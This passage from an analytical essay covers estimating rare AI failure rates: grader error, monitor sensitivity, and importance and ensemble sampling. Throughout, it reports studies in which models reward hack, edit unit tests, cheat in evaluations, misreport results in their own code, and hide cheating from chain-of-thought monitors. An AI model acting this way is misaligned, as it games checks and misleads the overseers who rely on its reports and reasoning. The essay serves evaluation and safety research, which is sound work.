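Reading the flagged runs takes fairly little time. In the example, reviewers would read 1,079 runs and confirm 80 failures, which would take about 180 hours at ten minutes per run.

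Finding the 20 missed failures is much harder, because they are scattered among 98,921 unflagged runs, or about one in 5,000. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged runs has an 82% chance of containing none of them. If it does contain none, the upper bound from the rule of three is a 0.3% failure rate among unflagged runs, which is almost 300 runs. The true failure rate across all runs could then be from 0.08% to 0.38%, and the sensitivity from 21% to 100%. Reviewers would have to read roughly 49,000 unflagged runs to find even ten of the missed failures, which would take one person about four years of full-time work.

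Uncertainty about the grader also widens the interval around the corrected rate. If the tester estimates $q$, $Se$ and $Sp$ from separate samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat q) + r^2\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{Se}) + (1-r)^2\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{Sp})}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

When $r$ is small, the factor $r^2$ makes the effect of uncertainty about sensitivity negligible, but uncertainty about specificity keeps nearly its full effect. With 100,000 graded runs and a grader whose sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the 95% interval in the example would run from 0.02% to 0.18%. If the tester had instead estimated sensitivity from 100 known failures and specificity from 1,000 known clean runs, the interval would run from below zero to about 0.9%.

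Confirming every flag by hand avoids most of this because it removes the false flags, so the tester no longer needs to know the specificity. The estimate becomes the number of confirmed failures divided by $n\,Se$. With 80 confirmed failures and sensitivity estimated from the same 100 known failures, the interval is about 0.08% to 0.13%. This seems clearly the better design for rare failures, but the estimate depends entirely on the sensitivity being right for the failures that occur in the test.

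Known failures are hard to collect. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes a lucky case from the training of an advanced OpenAI model. The model found two ways to avoid unit tests, and both spread to nearly every training environment. A simple text search could find them afterwards, so the researchers had a large set of known failures on which to check their monitor, GPT-4o.

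The monitor's sensitivity was 60% when it saw only the agent's actions and final outputs, and 95% when it could also read the agent's chain of thought. The 60% is an average of 80% for one hack and 40% for the other. A tester who knew only about the hack that was easier to detect would have assumed a sensitivity of 80% and underestimated the rate of the other hack by half.

One of the two hacks appeared in 77% of the runs that the reasoning monitor flagged. That figure probably understates the monitor's precision, because it checked for any kind of hack and some of the remaining flags were presumably correct.

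A tester without such a set can create failures on purpose, for example by training a copy of the model to misbehave, and see how many the grader catches. But deliberately created failures may be easier to recognise than the ones a model learns by itself. Failures that people have already noticed may also be easier to recognise than those still unnoticed.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in environments that tempt models to cheat. The few flagged runs at first looked like grader errors because the model's account of its solutions was so convincing, but a closer reading showed that the model had materially misreported numbers in its own code. A hurried reviewer would have thrown out correct flags and lowered the estimated cheating rate. Checking the code against the model's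 claims takes longer than reading the claims, so the ten minutes per run given above may be too short.

### Cheating that models don't disclose

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, models have to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system while following set rules. AISI counts a run as cheating if the model tries to reach the goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, even if the attempt fails. None of the prompts asked the models to cheat.

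A language model read the reasoning and actions in each run and judged whether they included an attempt to cheat. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false flags, and checked it for missed cases against examples that people had found by hand. There were 475 runs for each of five models, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The last two columns here show what the true rates would be if the monitor had no false flags and caught 90% or 50% of attempts:

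| Model | Flagged runs | True rate if $Se = 0.9$ | True rate if $Se = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 15.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 14.0% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 12.7% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 10.1% | 18.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 8.7% | 15.6% |

AISI describes its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. But the flagged rate is below the true rate only if missed attempts outnumber false flags. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98, for example, a true rate of 8% would produce a flagged rate of about 9%. AISI's work on false flags makes such an overestimate less likely, but at rates this low, even a few false flags could outnumber the missed attempts.

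The ranking also assumes that the monitor is equally sensitive for every model. If it caught 90% of GPT-5.4's attempts and only half of Mythos Preview's, the two models would have nearly the same true rate, about 16%. Nothing in the study suggests a difference that large, but AISI found that the models favoured different kinds of cheating, and a monitor is unlikely to detect them all equally well.

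When AISI asked the models afterwards about what they had done, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described the action openly but said that the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding, so the second result does not measure how often they concealed the cheating. A developer who measures cheating by asking the model therefore has to decide whether "I did this, and it was allowed" counts as a disclosure.

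Written reasoning was no more reliable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* cites AISI charts in which 87% of Claude Opus 4.7's cheating cases had no written reasoning for the relevant action. This is because the model determines when it reasons in writing. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cases, the reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

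These percentages cover only the cheating that AISI's monitor detected, but they show how misleading a grader that reads only the reasoning would be. It could catch at most about 60% of Sol's detected cases and 13% of Opus 4.7's. The measured rates would then be about 7.6% and 1.2%, so Opus 4.7 would seem to cheat less than a sixth as often as Sol, whereas its rate with the full monitor was about 70% of Sol's.

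### When training changes the grader's sensitivity

The same problem can arise between two versions of one model. Suppose a model fails in 10% of runs both before and after a mitigation, but the mitigation makes the failures harder to recognise. If the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and there are no false flags, the measured failure rate drops from 9% to 4.5%. The developer would then report that the mitigation was 50% effective, even though the true failure rate did not change.

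With no false flags, the apparent efficacy is

$$E_{\text{apparent}} = 1 - \frac{r_1\,Se_1}{r_0\,Se_0}$$

where the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the model without and with the mitigation. If the two sensitivities are equal, they cancel, and even a poor grader gives the right efficacy. If they aren't, the Rogan–Gladen correction helps only when the tester has estimated the sensitivity again on the mitigated model. Using the old value of 0.9 for both versions would leave the error of 50% in place.

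Sensitivity can fall even if no individual failure becomes harder to detect. Suppose that, out of 100 failures, 80 are obvious ones that the grader always catches and 20 are subtle ones that it catches half the time. Its overall sensitivity is 90%. If a mitigation removes all the obvious failures and none of the subtle ones, 20 remain and the grader flags ten of them, so its sensitivity falls to 50%. Flags fall from 90 to 10, which makes the mitigation appear 89% effective when it actually removed 80% of failures. Mitigations that rely on a monitor seem especially prone to this, because they remove the failures that the monitor can detect.

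Training can also make the same failure harder to detect. Baker and colleagues studied this in a separate experiment with a less advanced model. The agent had to make failing unit tests pass, and it could edit the tests although it was instructed not to. The researchers could detect this cheating without a monitor by restoring the original tests and rerunning them. If the code had passed the edited tests but failed the originals, the agent had cheated.

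The first agent was rewarded only for passing the tests. It cheated more and more often, and by about halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor could detect almost every case from the agent's written reasoning. The second agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. It cheated less than the first and produced more honest solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's sensitivity fell to near zero.

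The mitigation partly worked, but a developer with only the monitor would have concluded that it worked almost perfectly. For illustration, if cheating had fallen from 50% to 30% of runs while the monitor's sensitivity fell from 1 to 0.02, the measured rate would have dropped from 50% to 0.6%. The mitigation would have appeared to cut cheating by about 99%, when the true reduction was 40%.

Early in training, the penalty had produced more honest solutions and no more cheating than training without it. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer with a reliable measure of cheating could stop training before the monitor fails. Few real tasks have such a measure, so they suggest not putting this kind of pressure on the written reasoning, even if performance suffers somewhat. Their own measure covered only one kind of cheating.

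### Google's figures and their denominators

In a more recent case, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites this case to explain why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The model was not Gemini 4 Argon, and the figures come from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

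During training, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions.

It is tempting to read the 61% as a fall in the number of openly discussed hacks and to conclude that hacking as a whole declined. But the 61% is about terminology. A model can use fewer such words per hack without hacking less. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of all hacks, and the total may have changed between the two measurements, so the shares alone don't show whether there were more hacks or fewer. Three assumptions about the total give very different results:

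| Assumption | Change in all hacks | Change in openly discussed hacks | Change in silent hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total unchanged | 0% | −28% | 3.3 times as many |
| Total rose in line with the solution features | +26% | −10% | 4.1 times as many |
| Openly discussed hacks fell by 61% | −46% | −61% | 1.8 times as many |

The number of silent hacks rises in every row, but the total number of hacks can rise or fall. The best evidence about the total is the solution features, which suggest an increase and don't depend on what the model wrote. But they are only associated with hacking, so the 26% is not an exact measure of the growth in hacks.

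A grader that relied on the reasoning could have caught at most 88.8% of hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the total did rise by 26%, detected hacks would have fallen by about 10%, and the penalty would have seemed slightly effective even though it had made hacking more common.

In a comparable Google run, the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, although two training runs can't show how large the effect would usually be. Google's result agrees with that of Baker and colleagues on detectability, but hacking fell in their experiment at OpenAI and seems to have risen in Google's. The change in what a model writes about its hacks is therefore a poor guide even to whether hacking rose or fell.

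### Tests used for training or selection

Training a model to score well on a test favours any change that lowers the flagged rate, whether the model fails less often or fails in ways the grader misses. Choosing between finished versions of a model based on their test scores has a similar effect, even if the test isn't used in training. Suppose checkpoint A (a saved version of the model) fails in 2% of runs and the grader catches 90% of its failures, while checkpoint B fails in 3% and the grader catches half. With no false flags, the measured rates are 1.8% and 1.5%, so the developer would choose B even though it fails more often.

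Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest failures also tends to make its failure rate look too low, even with a perfect grader. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 2%, and the developer tests each in 500 independent runs. Each should have about ten failures, but the lowest of the ten counts will be 5.5 on average, a measured rate of about 1.1%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse: selecting the lowest result biases the estimate for the chosen checkpoint downward, even though the test was unbiased for each checkpoint before the selection.

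*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* includes a small example in the opposite direction. The experimenter wanted to produce models that reward hack at the word game Wordle, and set criteria for identifying them. One candidate met the criteria but failed when the experimenter repeated the test, so the experimenter had to withdraw it as a case of the winner's curse.

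The strongest hacker that did hold up shows how selecting on a flawed measure can favour the wrong model. It solved 64.5% of games, compared with 53.0% for the model it came from, so a developer choosing by the share of games solved would have picked it. But it took longer to solve them, and on a score that gives more credit for quick solutions it fell from 0.245 to 0.207. This was a very small model in a toy setting with a single random seed, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

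The usual remedy is a held-out grader, which the developer has not used to train the model or choose a checkpoint. Running it on fresh runs of the chosen checkpoint removes the bias from luck. In the example with ten checkpoints, another 500 runs would give the correct 2% on average. A held-out grader can also catch failures that exploit a peculiarity of the training grader. If a model fails in 3% of runs, the training grader might flag 0.3% of runs, while a held-out grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 would flag 2.4%. The gap would be a sign that training had affected the training grader's sensitivity.

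A held-out grader does not reveal missed failures if it has the same blind spots as the original grader. Two different language models that read the same uninformative reasoning may both miss 90% of failures. If the true rate were 3%, both would report 0.3%, and their agreement would look like confirmation. A held-out grader is more useful if it relies on different evidence, as Baker and colleagues' check did when it reran the original tests. Its results should still be checked against human review of unflagged runs from the final model, even though that review is expensive.

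If training covered situations like those in the test, as with Anthropic's fictional dilemmas, the developer needs new test situations as well as a new grader.

A held-out grader also stops being held out if the developer keeps acting on its results. If the developer makes a new version after each failed attempt, one will eventually pass by luck, even if none is any better.

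## Estimating very rare failures by changing how runs are sampled

Even with a perfect grader, a developer needs a very large test to estimate the rate of a very rare failure. In $n$ independent runs with a small failure rate $r$, the standard error of the estimate is about $\sqrt{r/n}$. Dividing this by $r$ gives the relative standard error, $1/\sqrt{nr}$, and setting that to 10% gives

$$n \approx \frac{100}{r}$$

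The developer therefore needs enough runs to see about 100 failures. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that means ten million runs, or about 1,100 years of running time for agent tasks that take an hour each. For a rate of one in a billion, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 100 billion runs are needed.

A rough estimate takes fewer runs. For a failure rate $r$, the $3/r$ runs given by the rule of three are usually enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of ten. That is 300,000 runs for a rate of 1 in 100,000. Researchers have tried to reduce the number of runs needed by sampling in a way that makes failures more common and then correcting the estimate for the change.

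### Importance sampling

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model produces run $x$, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if that run is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate is the sum of $p(x)f(x)$ over all possible runs. Now take an altered model that produces run $x$ with probability $q(x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ changes nothing:

$$r = \sum_x p(x)f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

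The right-hand side is an average over runs of the altered model. A tester can therefore draw $n$ runs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the altered model, give each failure the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, and average:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i)$$

This method is called importance sampling. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. The weights are easy to compute for a language model because it assigns a probability to each token it generates, and the probability of the whole text is the product of these token probabilities.

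Suppose a coding agent cheats in 1 run out of 100,000, either by editing the tests or by hard-coding the expected answers. For simplicity, suppose also that all runs with the same kind of cheating have the same weight. The table gives the rates for the agent and for two altered versions of it:

| Kind of cheating | Original | Altered version A | Weight under A | Altered version B | Weight under B |
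|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | 8 in a million | 20% | 0.00004 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 |
| Hard-coding answers | 2 in a million | 5% | 0.00004 | 25% | 0.000008 |

In 1,000 runs, version A should cheat about 250 times. Each cheating run has a weight of 0.00004, so the estimate is 250 × 0.00004 / 1,000, which equals the true rate of 1 in 100,000. Its relative standard error is about 5.5%. Plain sampling would need about 33 million runs to be as precise.

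### When the altered model misses some failures

Version B also cheats in about a quarter of its runs, but almost always by hard-coding answers. In 99% of evaluations with 1,000 runs, it never edits the tests, and the estimate is about 2 in a million, a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining 1%, a single run that edits the tests has a weight of 0.8 and pushes the estimate to about 80 times the true rate. The average over many evaluations is still correct, but a developer who runs only one will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

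Nothing in the results would reveal the error. The 250 or so failures all have the same weight, so the standard error calculated from them would be about 5.5%, just as for version A. The true relative standard error is about 800%. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage, and split the relative variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)}{r^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-s}{s}+\frac{D}{s}\right]$$

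Here $s$ is the share of the altered model's runs that fail, and $D$ measures how much its mix of failures differs from the original model's. $D$ is zero for version A and about 16,000 for version B. Making failures more common reduces the first part but can greatly increase the second if the extra failures are mostly of one kind. A tester can't measure $D$ reliably from the altered model's runs, because the failures that contribute most to it rarely appear in them.

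Importance sampling is therefore much better at showing that a failure is common than at showing that it is rare. An estimate that is never negative and is correct on average can exceed 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of tests, since otherwise its average would be too high. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a true rate of at least 1 in 2 million, however badly the tester chose the altered model. The method gives no similar upper bound. To rule out a kind of failure that the altered model never produces, the tester needs either about $3/r$ runs of the original model, as in the rule of three, or another reason to think the altered model can produce every kind of failure the original can.

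### Rare prompts and rare outputs

An overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that the failure is a rare output, with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 on every prompt, or that it comes from rare prompts, with one prompt in 100,000 producing it every time. If the baseline rate is the same in every context, a leaky mitigation leaves rare outputs, while an all-or-nothing mitigation that protects nearly every context leaves rare prompts. Most estimation methods address only one of these cases, and a very accurate estimate for one prompt doesn't show whether another prompt is unprotected.

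Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced low-probability estimation for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Despite the title, they studied rare prompts. They ran small models with one, two or four layers at temperature 0, so each input had only one possible output and only the choice of input was random. They estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. Inputs were random strings of tokens in eight styles, such as Python code or Spanish words.

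To get reference rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per style. They then picked 256 target tokens with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and gave each method a budget of about 65,000 model calls. Plain sampling would almost never produce a given target token within that budget.

Two of the methods use importance sampling over inputs. The first calculates how much each possible input token pushes the model towards the target, then samples the token at each position independently, favouring those that push more strongly. The second takes a random walk through the possible inputs, repeatedly proposing to replace one token and accepting or rejecting the change by a rule that favours inputs likely to trigger the target. The random walk can find combinations of tokens that work only together. The independent method did better on the smaller models, and the random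 walk did better on the larger ones.

The paper's other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the event's probability without searching for inputs that trigger it. The better version records the model's internal activity on $n$ random inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, treating them as independent, and counts how many of the $n^2$ combinations would produce the target. This beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling.

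Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing, because importance sampling works only if the search finds a failure. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular hash, but treating the hash as random makes it easy to calculate how often a random input would do so. A hidden trigger for misbehaviour could be similarly hard to find.

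At a rate of $10^{-9}$, the reference is itself uncertain because it rests on about four occurrences. The researchers also adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, using a formula fitted to the known rates, but a developer measuring a real failure would have no known rates to fit. The events are also much simpler than misbehaviour, since they are single tokens that a developer could just block.

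### Steering a model towards harmful answers

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of rare outputs that are more like real failures. It used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model's answers were randomly sampled 10,000 times per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

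The altered model is the original with a steering vector added to its internal activity. The vector is the average activity on a set of harmful examples minus the average on a set of harmless ones. Three settings are adjusted to keep the altered model close to the original: the strength of the vector, how far to blend the two models' probabilities for each token, and the point in the answer at which the original model takes over. These settings are chosen using a trial on a tenth of the requests.

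The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers give 1 in 10,000 as an example of a probability they can estimate with 500 samples. However, a prompt with that failure rate has a 37% chance of producing no failures in 10,000 plain samples, and the comparison left out prompts that produced none. The evidence is therefore better for rates around 1 in 1,000 than for 1 in 10,000.

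Small changes in wording affected the estimates far more than these errors did. The researchers had another model write 25 rewordings of each request, none intended to get past the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. The lower figure is far too small to check with 10,000 samples, and under-coverage could have made it too low. But the higher figure is easy to confirm by plain sampling, and it shows that a low rate on one prompt is weak evidence of a low rate even on a prompt with the same meaning.

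### Reward hacks early in training

Ideally, a developer would detect reward hacking during training while it is still too rare to observe. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to do this by prefilling a model's reasoning, which means writing its first few words and letting the model continue. The model was GPT-OSS-20b, and it worked on programming problems that had flawed checkers and included a hint about each flaw.

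The researchers first trained a copy of the subject model, called the donor, on hacked solutions without reasoning. When the donor then reasoned before answering, its reasoning often led towards a hack but still sounded like the subject's. They used the opening words of this reasoning as prefills for the subject, and weighted each resulting hack by the subject's probability of writing those words divided by the donor's. With five-word prefills, the donor's were typically about 400,000 times as probable under the subject as ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and led to a hack eight times as often.

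The researchers compared the estimates with plain sampling of up to 64 attempts per problem, at several points as the subject learned to hack:

| Checkpoint | Hacking rate from plain sampling | Importance sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 44% | 110% |

Early on, the estimates were about 100,000 times too low, and they became roughly right only once hacking was common enough to measure directly. The last estimate is above 100%, which can happen because the weights have no upper limit.

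The early error is a clear case of under-coverage. The prefills led the subject to reason about exploiting the checker, but most early hacks involved no such reasoning. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the hacks found by plain sampling had no words like "exploit" or "cheat" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. The early hacks looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning happening to produce code that exploited the flaw. A developer who trusted the first estimate would have concluded that the model hacked 3 times in a billion attempts, when it did so about 3 times in 10,000.

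The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. By the second cutoff, its slope ranked all six cases in which a model later hacked more than 10% of the time above all ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated data, so the test mostly separated models trained to hack from models that weren't. Training also used supervised examples instead of reinforcement learning, and the method has not yet been shown to predict which hacks a model will discover for itself.

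### Training the altered model

Iterative unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, changes the model's weights to make a chosen failure more likely. It also estimates rare outputs for a fixed prompt. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The altered model, which starts as a copy of the original, produces 128 runs.
2. A training step raises a score that measures how close each run is to the failure, and penalises the altered model for departing from the original's probabilities at each token.
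3. The method compares the importance weights of the runs, and strengthens the penalty if they are too uneven.

After 300 rounds, the researchers freeze the altered model and use fresh runs for the estimate. The score can rise before any failure occurs, so the method doesn't need examples of the failure, whereas the steering method of Angell and colleagues does.

The score need not match the failure exactly. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, a score for the delete command alone could guide the training. Runs that delete data without first gaining extra permissions would waste some samples but would not bias the estimate. A score that favours only some kinds of failure is much worse, because the altered model will then produce too few of the others, like version B in the coding example.

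Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two older models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with outputs of up to 50 tokens. Most of the tests measured how often a particular token appeared anywhere in the output. The reference rates for these events could be very precise because the model assigns a probability to the target token at every step, even when it writes something else. Adding up the chances of a first appearance therefore gives an estimate from every ordinary run. For the rarest events on GPT-2, with rates near $10^{-9}$, the reference rates had a relative error below 1%.

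The table shows how many runs it took to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference. The last column compares total compute, including the compute used to train the altered model.

| Event on GPT-2 Small | Reference rate | Plain runs | Runs of the altered model | Saving in computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 50 (average of ten events) | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
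| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was", "and", in any order | $6.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 455 | 256 | None (146 times dearer) |

These are by far the largest verified savings for rare outputs, but they depend on the kind of event. The savings were much smaller when three words could appear in any order, because the altered model had to cover every order. Real misbehaviour can usually happen in many more ways. The savings were also generally smaller on Gemma-2, the larger model, and shrank as the required accuracy rose. The altered model must also be trained separately for each event, on about 38,000 runs, which would take a lot of compute for a developer with many prompts and many kinds of failure.

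The researchers also compared their method with the one in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), a sampling method that leaves the model unchanged. It starts from one output, repeatedly cuts it at a random point and regenerates the rest, and accepts or rejects each new version by a rule that favours unusual scores. Dorman and colleagues used it to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. In the comparison, it was accurate for moderately rare tokens but never produced one with a rate below about $10^{-5}$. Small edits probably make it hard to reach failures that look quite unlike ordinary outputs. However, the researchers chose the events for the comparison and were testing a competing method, so the results may not show this one at its best.

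### Weighted ensemble sampling

Evaluators can also leave the model unchanged and spend more of the budget on outputs that seem to be heading towards failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique that scientists have long used to simulate molecules.

Suppose the model starts 100 answers to the same prompt, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, the tester pauses them and sorts them into two groups. If 98 look harmless and 2 look likely to become failures, the groups' total weights are 0.98 and 0.02. The tester then draws 50 answers from each group, copying some and dropping others, and divides each group's weight equally among its 50. Each answer in the harmless group now has a weight of 0.0196, and each in the other group has a weight of 0.0004. The model continues all 100 answers, and the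 tester repeats the process at later pauses.

The estimate is the total weight of the answers that end in failure. If there were only one pause, and ten of the promising answers failed but none of the others did, the estimate would be 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, though poor grouping makes it less precise.

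The best grouping would use each answer's true chance of ending in failure, which nobody knows. A harm score for the text so far is a natural substitute, but it is not very informative for the first few tokens. The method therefore groups early text by similarities in the model's internal activity and switches to the harm score later.

The experiment estimated how often a 33-million-parameter story model would turn a given opening into a toxic story. Plain sampling of about a million stories produced 13 toxic ones, a reference rate of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. With a budget of 14,336 samples, the best grouping was as precise as plain sampling with 2.16 times as many samples. Grouping by the harm score alone was only as precise as plain sampling with 0.38 times as many, and random grouping with 0.18 times as many, so a bad choice of grouping was worse than plain sampling.

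For one grouping, the average of 40 estimates was within 1% of the reference, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy. Individual estimates had a standard deviation larger than the rate, so even the average was uncertain by about 26%. Grouping had a clearer advantage in avoiding estimates of zero. With the same budget, plain sampling would produce no toxic story in about 84% of tests, compared with 2.9% for the best grouping.

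On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tested the method on harmful requests with failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, using 1,024 samples for each. Estimates for the two more common failures varied by roughly 20%, about as much as they would have with plain sampling. Estimates for the rarest varied by about 27%, compared with the roughly 60% expected from plain sampling. These figures come from only five repetitions, but it makes sense that the method would help most where plain sampling produces few failures.

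Weighted ensemble sampling also gives more accurate estimates than the steering method when old samples are reused after the developer changes the definition of failure. In one test, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000, and made new estimates from the old samples. The steering method's estimate was 58% too low, because its altered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Estimates from weighted ensemble sampling were within 15% of the reference rate, and most were within about 2%.

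### Scoring the estimators

The score used to compare methods can determine which one looks best. A common score is the relative squared error, $(\hat r/r - 1)^2$. An estimate of zero has an error of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. This favours methods that miss failures, although missing failures is usually more dangerous than overestimating their rate.

Repeating the test only a few times makes the problem worse. Version B's average relative squared error is about 64, nearly all of it from the 1% of tests with a huge overestimate. Fifty tests would have a 60% chance of including none of these, and the measured average would then be about 0.64. Yang and colleagues instead count how many factors of ten separate each estimate from the truth, and report the 95th percentile. With this measure, an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor count equally,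 and an estimate of zero has an infinite error.

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, $r/\hat r - \ln(r/\hat r) - 1$. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero again has an infinite loss, so they needed their adjustment based on known rates.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalise underestimates:

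$$L(r,\hat r) = \int_r^{\hat r} \frac{t-r}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the loss penalises overestimates and underestimates by the same factor about equally, and higher values of $\alpha$ penalise underestimates more. When $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, it is the Itakura–Saito loss. The loss is also rescaled to depend mainly on the ratio of the estimate to the truth, so that events of different rarity can be compared.

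Parulekar and Liu applied it to Wu and Hilton's benchmark without the earlier adjustment. The importance sampling methods, which had ranked first in the original study, often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that works on the model's internal activity. In each round, it keeps the samples closest to producing the target and makes varied copies of them. It then multiplies the fractions kept in each round to estimate how often the target occurs. For example, eight rounds that each kept 10% would give a rate of $10^{-8}$.

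With $\alpha = 1.5$, the new method beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With $\alpha = 2$, extrapolation did better, because it tends to overestimate and so avoids the heaviest penalties. For a decision about releasing a model, the heavier penalty on underestimates seems right, but a method that always overestimates could make a safe model look unsafe. Computing these scores requires known rates, so they can't be used to check the estimate for a new failure.

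### Long agent runs

None of these methods has yet worked on long agent runs with tools. The lowest rates that researchers have checked are all for much simpler outputs:

| Work | What is rare | Lowest rate checked | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompts | $10^{-9}$ | One token |
| Parulekar and Liu | Prompts | $10^{-9}$ | One token |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs | $10^{-9}$ | Up to 50 tokens |
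| Liu and colleagues | Outputs | $10^{-5}$ | Short stories, and single answers at higher rates |
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs | About $10^{-4}$ | Single answers |
| EleutherAI | Outputs | $3 \times 10^{-4}$, where the estimate failed | Reasoning and a program |

Importance sampling is hard to use on long runs because a run's weight is the product of the probability ratios at all its tokens. Suppose that the logarithm of the ratio at each token varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 50 tokens, the weights typically vary by a factor of about 1.4. Over 10,000 tokens, they typically vary by a factor of about 150, and a few runs have enormous weights. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution, estimating the failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% would take more than seven trillion runs, even if every run of the altered model failed.

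Altering only a short stretch of the run keeps the importance weights manageable. Angell and colleagues do this by switching to the original model partway through an answer. This helps only if the altered stretch makes the failure likely, and it may not. In EleutherAI's experiment, the early hacks did not begin with any recognisable intention. An agent might also decide to cheat only after hours of failed attempts.

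Tools themselves are less of a problem for the mathematics. If a tool responds the same way to the same action from either model, the probabilities of its responses cancel in $p(x)/q(x)$, and only the model's own words affect the weight. Angell and colleagues give a formula of this kind for conversations with a simulated user, but leave testing it to future work.

Weighted ensemble sampling avoids the product of ratios, so it may suit long runs better. But the tester would have to copy an agent partway through a run, including its files and the state of every tool. The tester would also need a good early sign of trouble to group the runs by.

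False flags are also still a problem, because every method estimates how often the grader would flag a run, whether or not the flag is correct. The tester can reduce this error by reading the flagged runs with the largest weights, since a few of them often make up most of the estimate.

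## Forecasting large deployments from small tests

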